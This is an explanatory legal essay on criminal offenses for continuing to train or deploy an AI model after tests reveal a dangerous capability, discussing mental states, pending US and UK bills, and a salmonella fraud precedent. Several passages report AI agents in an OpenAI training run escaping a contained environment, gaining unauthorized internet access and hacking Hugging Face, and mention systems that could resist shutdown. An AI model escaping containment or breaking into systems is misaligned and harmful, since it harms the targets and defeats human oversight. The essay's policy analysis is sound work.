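# Offenses for Continuing AI Training or Deployment After a Dangerous Capability Is Found

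## What the offense would punish and the ideas it rests on

A legislature that wants to criminalize dangerous artificial intelligence has to decide at what point in a model's development or use the crime occurs. This is awkward because developers of large AI models don't know beforehand everything their models will be able to do. They train a model for weeks or months and test the result. Sometimes the tests reveal a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that law or policy lists as a threat to many people, such as giving substantial help in making a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its models as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In June 2026 the company reported that one of its models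 had reached that level.

The bluntest response is a creation offense, which would make it a crime to build a model with a specified dangerous capability, whether or not the builder expected it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a roughly similar ban. Their bill would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance, according to an opinion piece at Common Dreams, a progressive news site. If violating such a ban were a crime, it could apply to a team that didn't expect the capability and learned of it only from test results.

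A threshold based on computing power is easier to define, since a developer can calculate how much it will use before it starts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill with civil penalties, uses this kind of threshold. Representative Lieu's office says in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* that the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Few companies would cross such a threshold without noticing. But the money spent on a model is a poor measure of what it can do, and a criminal law that relied on spending alone would cover expensive models that turned out to be harmless. It would also miss some cheap models that are dangerous, since, as Ramakrishnan points out, a little extra training or added software can often significantly improve a model's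 performance on a task.

Under the remaining design, the proceeding offense, a developer commits a crime by continuing to train, use, release or transfer an AI model after learning that the model has a specified dangerous capability. A developer surprised by test results has not yet committed a crime under this rule, and its liability depends on what it does next. The offense therefore depends heavily on the qualifying finding, which is the test result or other evidence that the law treats as triggering a duty to stop or to add safeguards.

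### How a developer finds out what a model can do

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Models differ mostly in their weights, the vast set of numbers inside them, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it. Engineers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Training starts, in Ramakrishnan's description, with more or less random weights. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over a large share of the text on the internet. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue a passage and do little else.

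The model's remaining abilities come from post-training. Developers may show the model examples of good answers. They may also give it coding and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. Ramakrishnan credits the second method with most of the recent leap in those two fields. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, or connect it to software that lets it search the web, operate a computer or work with other models. Any of these steps may bring out abilities that an earlier version did not show.

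During a training run, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model that engineers can test, move to another machine, or restart from after a hardware failure. If training continues after a test, the weights change, and the test result strictly applies only to the earlier version. A statute would be nearly useless if developers could escape liability on that ground, so its drafters would have to extend the offense to later versions derived from the tested one.

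An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, run by the developer or by an outsider. Testing checkpoints during a training run gives early warning, while the developer can still stop and few people hold the weights. But a mild result at that stage is weak evidence about the finished model, because post-training and added tools come later. So developers test again at the end, when they can also try out the safeguards they plan to ship. Both rounds depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. If elicitation is weak, a dangerous model can get a reassuring score. Ramakrishnan adds that the most effective ways of drawing out a capability may become clear only after release, and diligence before release cannot fully remove that problem.

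"Deployment" can mean public release or internal use, in which a developer's own staff and systems use the model, especially for AI research. Internal use can begin well before any customer sees the model, and it carries its own risks. Ramakrishnan notes that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. An offense that applied only from public release onward would not have covered the decision to run that model.

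External deployment, or release, takes several forms. In a hosted release, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, tighten the safeguards or cut users off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can then neither monitor the model nor recall it, and a person with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away. Releases to selected users fall between these two. In 2026 Anthropic, another leading developer, held back the public release of a model with exceptional hacking abilities and first gave access to certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure. A proceeding offense would govern decisions of this kind, made when the developer already knows about the dangerous capability.

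### The act, the mental state and the moment they meet

Criminal liability generally needs two things, which lawyers still name in Latin. The actus reus is the conduct element: the act, omission or possession that the law forbids. The mens rea is the mental element. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners on criminal liability and generative AI, explains the pairing by the severity of punishment, which society mostly reserves for people who act deliberately. For a proceeding offense the conduct would be the further training, the internal use, the release or the handing over of weights. (Whether merely letting an automated run continue is an act at all, or only a failure to stop it, depends on the rules about omissions.)

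The Model Penal Code sorts mental states into four levels. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a model statute, and many American states have borrowed from it.

- **Purpose.** The person's conscious object is to do the forbidden thing or bring about the forbidden result. A developer who trains a model in order to obtain a bioweapons assistant acts purposely.
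- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that a relevant fact exists or, where the crime concerns a result, is aware that the result is practically certain to follow.
- **Recklessness.** The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- **Negligence.** The person ought to have been aware of such a risk and was not, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care.

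Much of this debate depends on the definition of knowledge, which sets different requirements for results and circumstances. Under a creation offense, the dangerous capability is a *result* of training. To convict someone of knowingly creating it, a prosecutor would have to show that the person was practically certain during training that the capability would emerge. Few developers would be that certain, though a company training the successor to a model that already has the capability might be. Under a proceeding offense, the capability is a *circumstance* that exists before the forbidden conduct begins, and the prosecutor has to show only that the person was aware of it. A separate difficulty is deciding how reliable a test must be before knowing its result counts as awareness.

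Federal statutes do not follow the Code's scheme and mostly use the terms "knowingly" or "willfully". Just Security explains that a person acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they don't know that a law forbids it. A person acts willfully if they also know that the conduct is unlawful. An offense for continuing after a dangerous capability is found could use either word. A chief executive who had read the test report but had never heard of the statute would have a defense only if the offense required acting "willfully".

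The mental state must also exist at the time of the act. Someone who takes another person's umbrella from a stand, honestly believing it to be her own, does not steal it by taking it, and discovering the mistake at home does not turn the earlier taking into theft. A legislature can, however, forbid later conduct. England's Theft Act 1968 treats a later decision to keep the thing, or to deal with it as its owner would, as an appropriation in itself. The proceeding offense works the same way. A developer who learns of a capability on a Friday did not knowingly create it the Monday before, but continuing the training on Saturday is new conduct, carried out with knowledge of the capability.

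### The law as it stands

There appears to be no federal offense of this kind in the United States. It is harder to rule one out in state or foreign criminal codes, but the best-known AI statutes take a different approach. California and New York require the largest developers to maintain safety frameworks and report incidents, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act. Ramakrishnan calls the oversight of foundation models, the broadly capable models at issue here, "anemic and haphazard" and expects ordinary injury lawsuits to fill much of the gap for now.

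General criminal law does reach some people who carry on despite a known danger, but the leading examples all began with a death. Just Security describes three. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money; the jury acquitted. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs, following many warning incidents, fatally attacked a neighbor. The state's supreme court held that the murder charge required awareness that she was endangering another person's life. Many states also punish reckless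 endangerment even when no one is injured, but that crime still requires conduct that puts someone in danger of death or serious harm, which would be hard to prove for a model that has never left the company's own computers.

Hacking law has a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without authorization. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* asks what happens when a company's autonomous program breaks into a computer and the company says it didn't know the program would. Just Security makes the broader point that the unpredictability of AI models arguably shields their makers wherever the law requires knowledge or willfulness.

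Several pending bills come closer. The closest is the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would make developers liable if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking capabilities and lacked reasonable safeguards. In November 2026, Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still described it as a proposal. The narrower GUARD Act would create new crimes for companies that knowingly give minors access to AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to Senator Blumenthal's office in *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots*. This resembles the part of a proceeding offense that covers release, since both punish knowingly providing a dangerous system, but it addresses a different danger. The bill, the U.S.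 Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), has reached the Senate calendar but has not become law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that a general federal duty on AI companies to take reasonable precautions was still under negotiation in September 2026 and was unlikely to pass.

### A fictional case

Arguments over this offense depend on who knew what, when they knew it, and what the company did afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains one model and runs evaluations that measure how many of 20 hazardous tasks the model can complete. The threshold for a dangerous capability is 5 tasks.

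| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Training starts. |
| 40 | A checkpoint passes 6 of the 20 tasks. |
| 43 | An outside evaluator gets 7 of 20. |
| 45 | The report reaches the head of safety. |
| 47 | The report reaches the chief executive. |
| 60 | Training ends. |
| 75 | The developer releases the model in hosted form. |
| 200 | The developer publishes the weights. |
| 400 | An outsider shows that the model has a second dangerous capability, which no test had found. |

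## The case for punishing the decision to proceed

In the fictional case, nobody at the company knew on day 1 that the model would cross the danger threshold. By day 47 the chief executive had a report showing that the model had crossed it. The company kept training the model for another 13 days, released it on day 75 and published its weights on day 200. A proceeding offense would punish the company for what its leaders chose to do once they knew, instead of punishing it, as a creation offense would, for a result that came as a surprise on day 40.

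### Warning, luck and proof

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that it is fair to punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. Under a creation offense, the only sure way for a developer to obey is to train no large models. After a dangerous capability is found, the developer can obey in more specific ways, by pausing the run, locking down the weights and postponing the release.

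Large developers can stop when they want to. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology over intrusions into other people's computers by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Dickinson Wright reports that the company, in its defense, points out that it slowed development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. A company facing a lawsuit has an interest in looking careful, but the example suggests that a developer can stop and stay in business.

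The offense also reduces the role of luck. Suppose two companies train models by the same method and with the same care, but only one of the models turns out to be able to help make a biological weapon. A creation offense would make only that company guilty, although both companies' staff behaved identically. Under a proceeding offense, neither company has committed a crime yet. Some luck remains, because only the unlucky company now faces an expensive choice, but criminal law already accepts this kind of luck. A driver who hits a pedestrian through no fault of her own must stop and commits a crime if she knowingly drives off, while an equally careful driver who hits nobody never has to make that decision.

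With a proceeding offense, prosecutors also wouldn't have to prove that anyone predicted what the model would do, which is a serious obstacle under hacking law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorized. No human at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge under the present statute. A prosecutor charging a proceeding offense would instead examine what the company already knew about its model's hacking ability when it decided to keep running it.

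Focusing on a human decision addresses a concern lawyers have raised about prosecuting developers. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event warned against automatically attributing criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. A proceeding offense doesn't need to do that, because the guilty mind is that of a person who learned of a finding and carried on.

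Knowing that some models have broken into computers is different from knowing that a particular model can. If general awareness were enough for a criminal conviction, every leading developer might count as having knowledge about every new model, and the proceeding offense would turn into a creation offense. Requiring a finding about the particular model prevents this. Some lawyers nevertheless think developers already know enough. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) makes a milder point about civil negligence claims, that more frequent hacking incidents could make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

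The remaining argument concerns evidence. Proving what an executive was thinking is usually hard, but AI developers write a lot down. An evaluation produces scores, a report and messages about the report, and a release produces a dated approval. A prosecutor could use these documents to show that the approval came after the evaluation.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, spoke about the summer's incidents at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. Johnson recounts him saying that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on those incidents would produce something like an indictment with the defendant's own confession. The remark illustrates how detailed the records can be. It is weaker as an argument about guilt, because the substitution adds human intent that was missing from the real events. An offense for deciding to proceed would not require that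 substitution, because the evidence would concern a decision people made.

Lawmakers could also require better records. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended at the same hearing that evaluations be mandatory during development and internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a task. But a developer that expects prosecutors to read its files might test less or write less down, which is probably the most serious practical objection to the offense.

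### The elements of the offense

A statute would have to turn this argument into elements that a prosecutor can prove. The following clause shows one way to do it.

**Illustrative clause (not taken from any bill)**

> 1. A person with authority over a covered model commits an offense if that person knows of a qualifying finding about the model and then trains it further, uses it, releases it or transfers its weights without approved safeguards for that activity. "Person" includes a company.
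> 2. A person who honestly and reasonably believes that approved safeguards are in force does not commit the offense.
> 3. "Covered model" means a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than [amount] of computing power, and any later version derived from it.
> 4. "Qualifying finding" means a written determination, by the developer or a registered evaluator, that a covered model has a capability listed in the schedule. The finding applies to later versions until a registered evaluator withdraws it.
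> 5. "Approved safeguards" means measures that [the agency] has approved in writing for the activity and that the developer is following.
> 6. It is not an offense to secure, test or delete a model, or to hand it to [the agency] or a registered evaluator, under conditions that [the agency] sets.

The definition of a covered model matters less here than it would in a creation offense. Computing power and money are poor measures of danger, but in this clause they only determine which developers are subject to the law, and no one commits the offense without a finding. The legislature can therefore set the threshold fairly low without punishing people for large but harmless models. Existing proposals set it high. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, and used as the basis for a draft federal bill, would cover only makers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million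 or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Such limits would leave out a small company that downloads a published model and trains away its safeguards. This clause covers that company because its version derives from a covered model.

The offense starts with a qualifying finding, so it helps if the finding has an author, a date and a recipient. A criminal statute could borrow from Anthropic's draft, under which outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to it within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. The government could then ask a court to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from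 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A criminal law could set a lower bar, since tests usually measure what a model can do and give little indication of how soon somebody will misuse it. It is harder to decide whether weaker evidence, such as an engineer's worried message, should count as a finding.

The clause requires knowledge of the *finding*. If it required knowledge of the capability instead, an executive could read an alarming report, sincerely decide that the evaluators were wrong, and lawfully go ahead. Under the clause, her disbelief is no defense. The drawback is that evaluators do make mistakes, and the executive may be right. Under paragraph 4, she can contest the result by asking a registered evaluator to withdraw the finding, but she has to wait for the answer. The clause doesn't require her to know that the statute exists,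 but it does excuse her if her legal department wrongly told her that the agency had approved the safeguards and she had good reason to believe it.

Paragraph 1 applies only to people with authority over the model, so it does not cover a junior engineer who follows instructions. It lists further training, use, release and transfer separately because each can do harm without the others. For example, Keith reports that Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Internet Caucus panel that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a training run between May and July. Before the attack, they turned a software package manager into a message board and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Keith adds that part of the resulting debate was about whether OpenAI acted quickly enough after it discovered what the agents were doing. That kind of delay would be at issue under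 a proceeding offense.

The offense would do damage without the exceptions in paragraph 6. In the fictional case, an outside evaluator tested the model on day 43, after the first finding on day 40. Testing means running the model, so a statute that banned all use would have made the confirming test a crime. Moving the weights to a more secure computer or handing them to the government would count as a transfer.

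Each exception also creates a loophole that the agency's conditions would have to close. Elicitation can involve further training, so a developer might keep improving its model and call the work a test. The agency could require isolated computers, a short list of staff and a written plan with an end date. Deletion could destroy evidence of an earlier crime, so the agency could require the developer to keep evaluation reports and logs, and perhaps to notify the agency before deleting the weights.

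### A full stop or safeguards

If the drafters struck out the words "without approved safeguards for that activity", the clause would forbid all further work on the model outside the exceptions. This stricter version is attractive because everyone can understand it and the prosecutor would need to prove only that the person knew of the finding and carried on. Courts would not have to hear experts disagree about the quality of a filter, and a developer could not win over a sympathetic regulator and continue much as before.

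Dangerous capabilities are often useful. A model that finds security holes in software can help criminals exploit them or help the software's owners repair them. When Anthropic held back its model with exceptional hacking abilities in 2026, it gave early access to those responsible for critical infrastructure. A rule requiring a full stop would have made this a crime, although it was arguably the most useful thing to do with the model. Unless it made an exception, the rule would also forbid the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. And if most leading models came to have at least one listed capability, the rule would amount to a ban on developing them, with penalties only for continuing after a test had found such a capability. A legislature that wants such a ban should debate it openly as one.

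The version with safeguards allows finer distinctions between activities. For further training, adequate safeguards might mean strong security around the weights and a training environment cut off from the internet. For internal use, they would include monitoring what the model does, and for hosted release, filtering requests and checking who the users are. It is hard to think of adequate safeguards for open-weight release, because people can remove them after downloading the weights. In the fictional case, the company might have lawfully finished training on day 60 and released the hosted model on day 75, if the agency had approved its safeguards for both. It would almost certainly not have got approval to publish the weights on day 200.

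All of this assumes that someone competent can judge the safeguards quickly. A careless approval would give the developer a complete defense, and a slow agency would turn the safeguards version of the offense back into a requirement to stop entirely. No U.S. agency has this job, though there are proposals for one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Energy Department test and approve advanced AI systems before deployment. Developers that deployed without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation has described the bill as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." That description is less apt for a proceeding offense with approved safeguards, because developers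 would need permission only after a dangerous capability was found. Florida's attorney general has suggested using private approvers. His civil suit against OpenAI asks a court to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails," according to Dickinson Wright.

For a serious crime, requiring advance approval of safeguards is better than requiring "reasonable" safeguards and leaving juries to decide what that means. The jury approach would avoid the need for an approver, but a developer would learn whether its safeguards were good enough only at its own trial, which undermines fair warning. For training, internal use and hosted release, requiring safeguards is also easier to defend than requiring a full stop. For publishing weights after a finding, the two requirements would have nearly the same effect, and a plain prohibition would be simpler.

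### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which resembles the safeguards version and relies on reasonableness. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says they introduced the bill.

Under the bill, an operator would fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, MeriTalk reports. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards when it "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offense.

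Like a proceeding offense, the part on developers requires awareness of a dangerous capability and a lack of safeguards, but it covers only hacking. Press accounts mention no formal finding that would mark when liability begins. They describe the wrong as failing to add safeguards, whereas a proceeding offense would define it as continuing the training, use or release.

They also leave it unclear whether a hack has to occur before a developer is liable. MeriTalk's and Graham's accounts both refer to liability for "hacking incidents", and Murphy said that company heads would face prison for "the damage done by their products". Those phrases suggest that a hack must come first. But the reported test for developers contains no such condition, and read on its own it would cover a company that left a capable agent unprotected even if the agent never attacked anyone. If the bill requires a hack,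 it creates a crime of causing harm through poor safeguards; otherwise, it comes close to a proceeding offense and could apply before anybody gets hurt.

The accounts give no prison terms or fines either. If the bill borrows its penalties from the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, that law offers a rough guide. Under it, a first offender who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes serious enough damage faces up to five years in prison. Murphy spoke of holding accountable both corporations and the executives responsible for the agents, but a sponsor's remark doesn't establish which executives a prosecutor could charge or what each would have to know.

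The phrase "had reason to know" appears to be a late addition that widens the proposal. Two days earlier, in a *Washington Post* article, Hawley proposed letting prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The change lowers the mental element considerably. In American tort law, a person has reason to know a fact if she holds information from which a reasonable person would infer it, even if she doesn't infer it herself. Suppose that the chief executive in the fictional case skims the report on day 47, takes it for a routine update and approves the next stage of training. She doesn't know of the capability, and she isn't reckless, because recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk. But she has reason to know, because the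 report gave her the facts and a reasonable executive would have understood them.

"Reason to know" is closer to negligence than to knowledge because it measures the executive against a reasonable person, not by what she actually thought. In Dickinson Wright's account of ordinary negligence claims, which uses almost the same words as the bill, a plaintiff would argue that a company deployed something it "knew or should have known was risky without reasonable safeguards". "Reason to know" is a little narrower than "should have known", which can include a duty to investigate. Either phrase could also cover people who would not be negligent under the Model Penal Code, which requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

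Negligence crimes exist, but American courts are wary of them. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to read a federal threats statute as punishing a man merely because a reasonable person would have understood his posts as threats. That statute did not specify a mental state, but Congress can explicitly set a lower standard. Federal drug law, for example, punishes people who distribute certain chemicals while having "reasonable cause to believe" that someone will use them to make drugs. Courts have disagreed about how close this standard is to actual knowledge.

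A recklessness standard would fall between requiring knowledge and requiring only "reason to know." The GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors, covers designing, developing or making available a chatbot knowingly or recklessly, according to the text on Bill Sponsor (2025), a legislation-tracking site. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. Recklessness would cover an executive who suspected that a report was bad and approved the release without reading it, but not one who honestly misunderstood the report. "Reason to know" would cover both, which would weaken the moral case for the offense because that case depends partly on a conscious choice.

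Hawley defends liability mainly as an incentive. According to MeriTalk, he told the September hearing that companies would "maybe" give more attention to how they develop and train their agents if they expected to be held responsible for them. His prediction is plausible, but no AI developer has yet had to respond to a law of this kind.

### The peanut company

In one food industry case, managers went to prison for carrying on after bad tests. Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, which made peanut paste and other ingredients at a plant in Blakely, Georgia. In 2008 and 2009, a salmonella outbreak traced to its products caused more than 700 confirmed illnesses and may have contributed to nine deaths.

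The company had laboratories test samples of its food. Several times the tests found salmonella and the company shipped food from the affected lots anyway, in some cases after a second test had come back negative. At other times it shipped food before the results arrived. Customers received certificates stating that the food was free of dangerous bacteria even when tests had found some or nobody had tested that food. In 2007, Parnell wrote "just ship it" in an email after learning that a shipment was waiting for test results.

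In *United States v. Parnell*, federal prosecutors charged Stewart Parnell with conspiracy, mail and wire fraud, obstruction of justice, and shipping adulterated and misbranded food with intent to defraud or mislead. His brother Michael, a food broker who dealt with the company, faced most of the same charges. A jury convicted both men in 2014. The next year a judge sentenced Stewart to 28 years in prison and Michael to 20. Mary Wilkerson, the plant's quality assurance manager, received five years for obstruction. Two former plant managers pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution.

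The case supports the claim that a company's own records can prove what its managers knew. Test results, certificates and emails showed the jury what happened and in what order. The court also treated the decision to ship as a grave wrong, regardless of who was to blame for the bacteria getting into the plant.

The Parnell case is a limited precedent for a proceeding offense, though, because its long sentences depended on fraud. Under federal law, shipping adulterated food is a misdemeanor even if the shipper knows nothing about the contamination. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison per count, if the shipper intends to defraud or mislead. Mail and wire fraud carry up to 20 years. A developer that published its alarming test results in full and then released the model would have deceived nobody, so most of the charges against Parnell would not apply to it, but a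 proceeding offense still would.

The tests are different too. Laboratories test for salmonella by published methods that show whether the bacteria grow from a sample. A negative result can mislead, since contamination can be patchy and the sample may miss it, but a properly confirmed positive is hard to dispute. In the fictional case, somebody chose the threshold of 5 tasks out of 20. Another evaluator might use harder tasks, or might elicit more from the model and get a higher score.

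Food law also establishes what a positive test result means. It defines food as adulterated if it contains a harmful substance that may make it injurious to health, and Parnell could not plausibly have argued that salmonella-contaminated, ready-to-eat peanut paste was fit to sell. No comparable federal standard sets how much help with a biological weapon, or how much skill at hacking, makes a model unlawful to release. Contaminated food also makes people ill when they eat it as intended, whereas a model's dangerous capability may do harm only if someone misuses it or the developer loses control. A legislature that wanted convictions as secure as Parnell's would have to specify the tests and thresholds, or appoint an agency to do so, and update them as models and testing methods changed.

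## The case for punishing creation or harm instead

People who want criminal penalties for dangerous AI disagree about whether the crime should begin when a dangerous capability is found. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental work, want it to begin earlier, when a developer builds the system. Others want it to begin later, when a system hurts somebody, and would judge the company by the precautions it took instead of what its leaders knew.

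### Why a finding may come too late

In the fictional case, the first finding came on day 40. The model probably acquired the dangerous capability earlier, though nobody can say on which day. In the meantime, an employee could have copied the weights, a foreign intelligence service could have stolen them, or the company's engineers could have used the model for their own research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the policy research institute RAND, lists about 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights. If a thief had taken the weights on day 39, the developer would not have committed a proceeding offense, because it had not yet made a finding.

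Events in 2026 give this argument some support, because the testing itself gave models their chance to do damage. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal evaluation at OpenAI with reduced safeguards. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluation runs and found three intrusions it had missed.

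A proceeding offense could still apply to some tests of this kind. If a company already had a qualifying finding about a model's hacking ability, the illustrative clause would allow further testing only under the agency's conditions, which would presumably include a sealed environment. The offense would not apply to the first test of a new model.

The argument is strongest for systems that could resist being switched off. The British MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI. It would restrict superintelligence and its precursors, and create criminal offenses punishable by large fines or imprisonment. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control and called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’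 AI*. If he is right, the duty to stop could arise only when the developer was no longer able to stop. Researchers disagree about that forecast, though, and private members' bills like his rarely become law.

Developers have a better chance of finding other dangerous capabilities before they cause harm. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does no harm while it sits on a well-guarded computer. Developers can also shorten the time between a capability emerging and their finding it by testing checkpoints more often, provided the tests are good at eliciting what the model can do.

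The risk of theft does expose a weakness in the illustrative clause. A developer could comply with the clause while keeping a dangerous model's weights on a poorly protected machine for years. Adding a duty to secure or delete the weights after a dangerous capability is found would answer part of the objection without making creation a crime.

Sanders's office has another reason to distrust rules triggered by the discovery of a dangerous capability. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and his office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. The promises were voluntary versions of such rules, so if the companies broke them, a legislature could conclude that the rules don't work or that they need penalties. The accusation also seems too sweeping, since OpenAI says it has held back a model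 that fell short of its safety standards.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. The bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

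The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between their one-page summary and the introduced bill. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the introduced bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' September 23 press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, no longer mentions easy modification.

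Without the phrase, a developer could stop one step short of the forbidden capability and leave the last bit of training to its customers. But the phrase would also have made a developer's guilt depend on what other people might manage to do with the model. Nobody can be sure how easy a modification is until somebody has tried it, so developers would have been more likely to commit the crime without knowing it.

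The introduced bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the listed traits, and it would count internal use as deployment.

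Separately, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

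Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could face up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly violate the bill. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, however, an AI developer can cross a capability threshold without expecting to.

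### A developer that reports at once

Suppose a company trains a model, learns from a test on day 40 that the model can automate AI research, and tells the department the same afternoon. No one faces prison for *developing* the model unless the decision-makers were reckless, and they were not reckless if they never saw the risk. A small company using an unusual method might never have considered that its model could gain this capability.

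The largest developers would find it hard to say the same. The sponsors say in their own release that AI models can already hack into computers and automate research. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A company that trains a more capable successor to a model with these abilities can hardly be surprised if the successor has them too.

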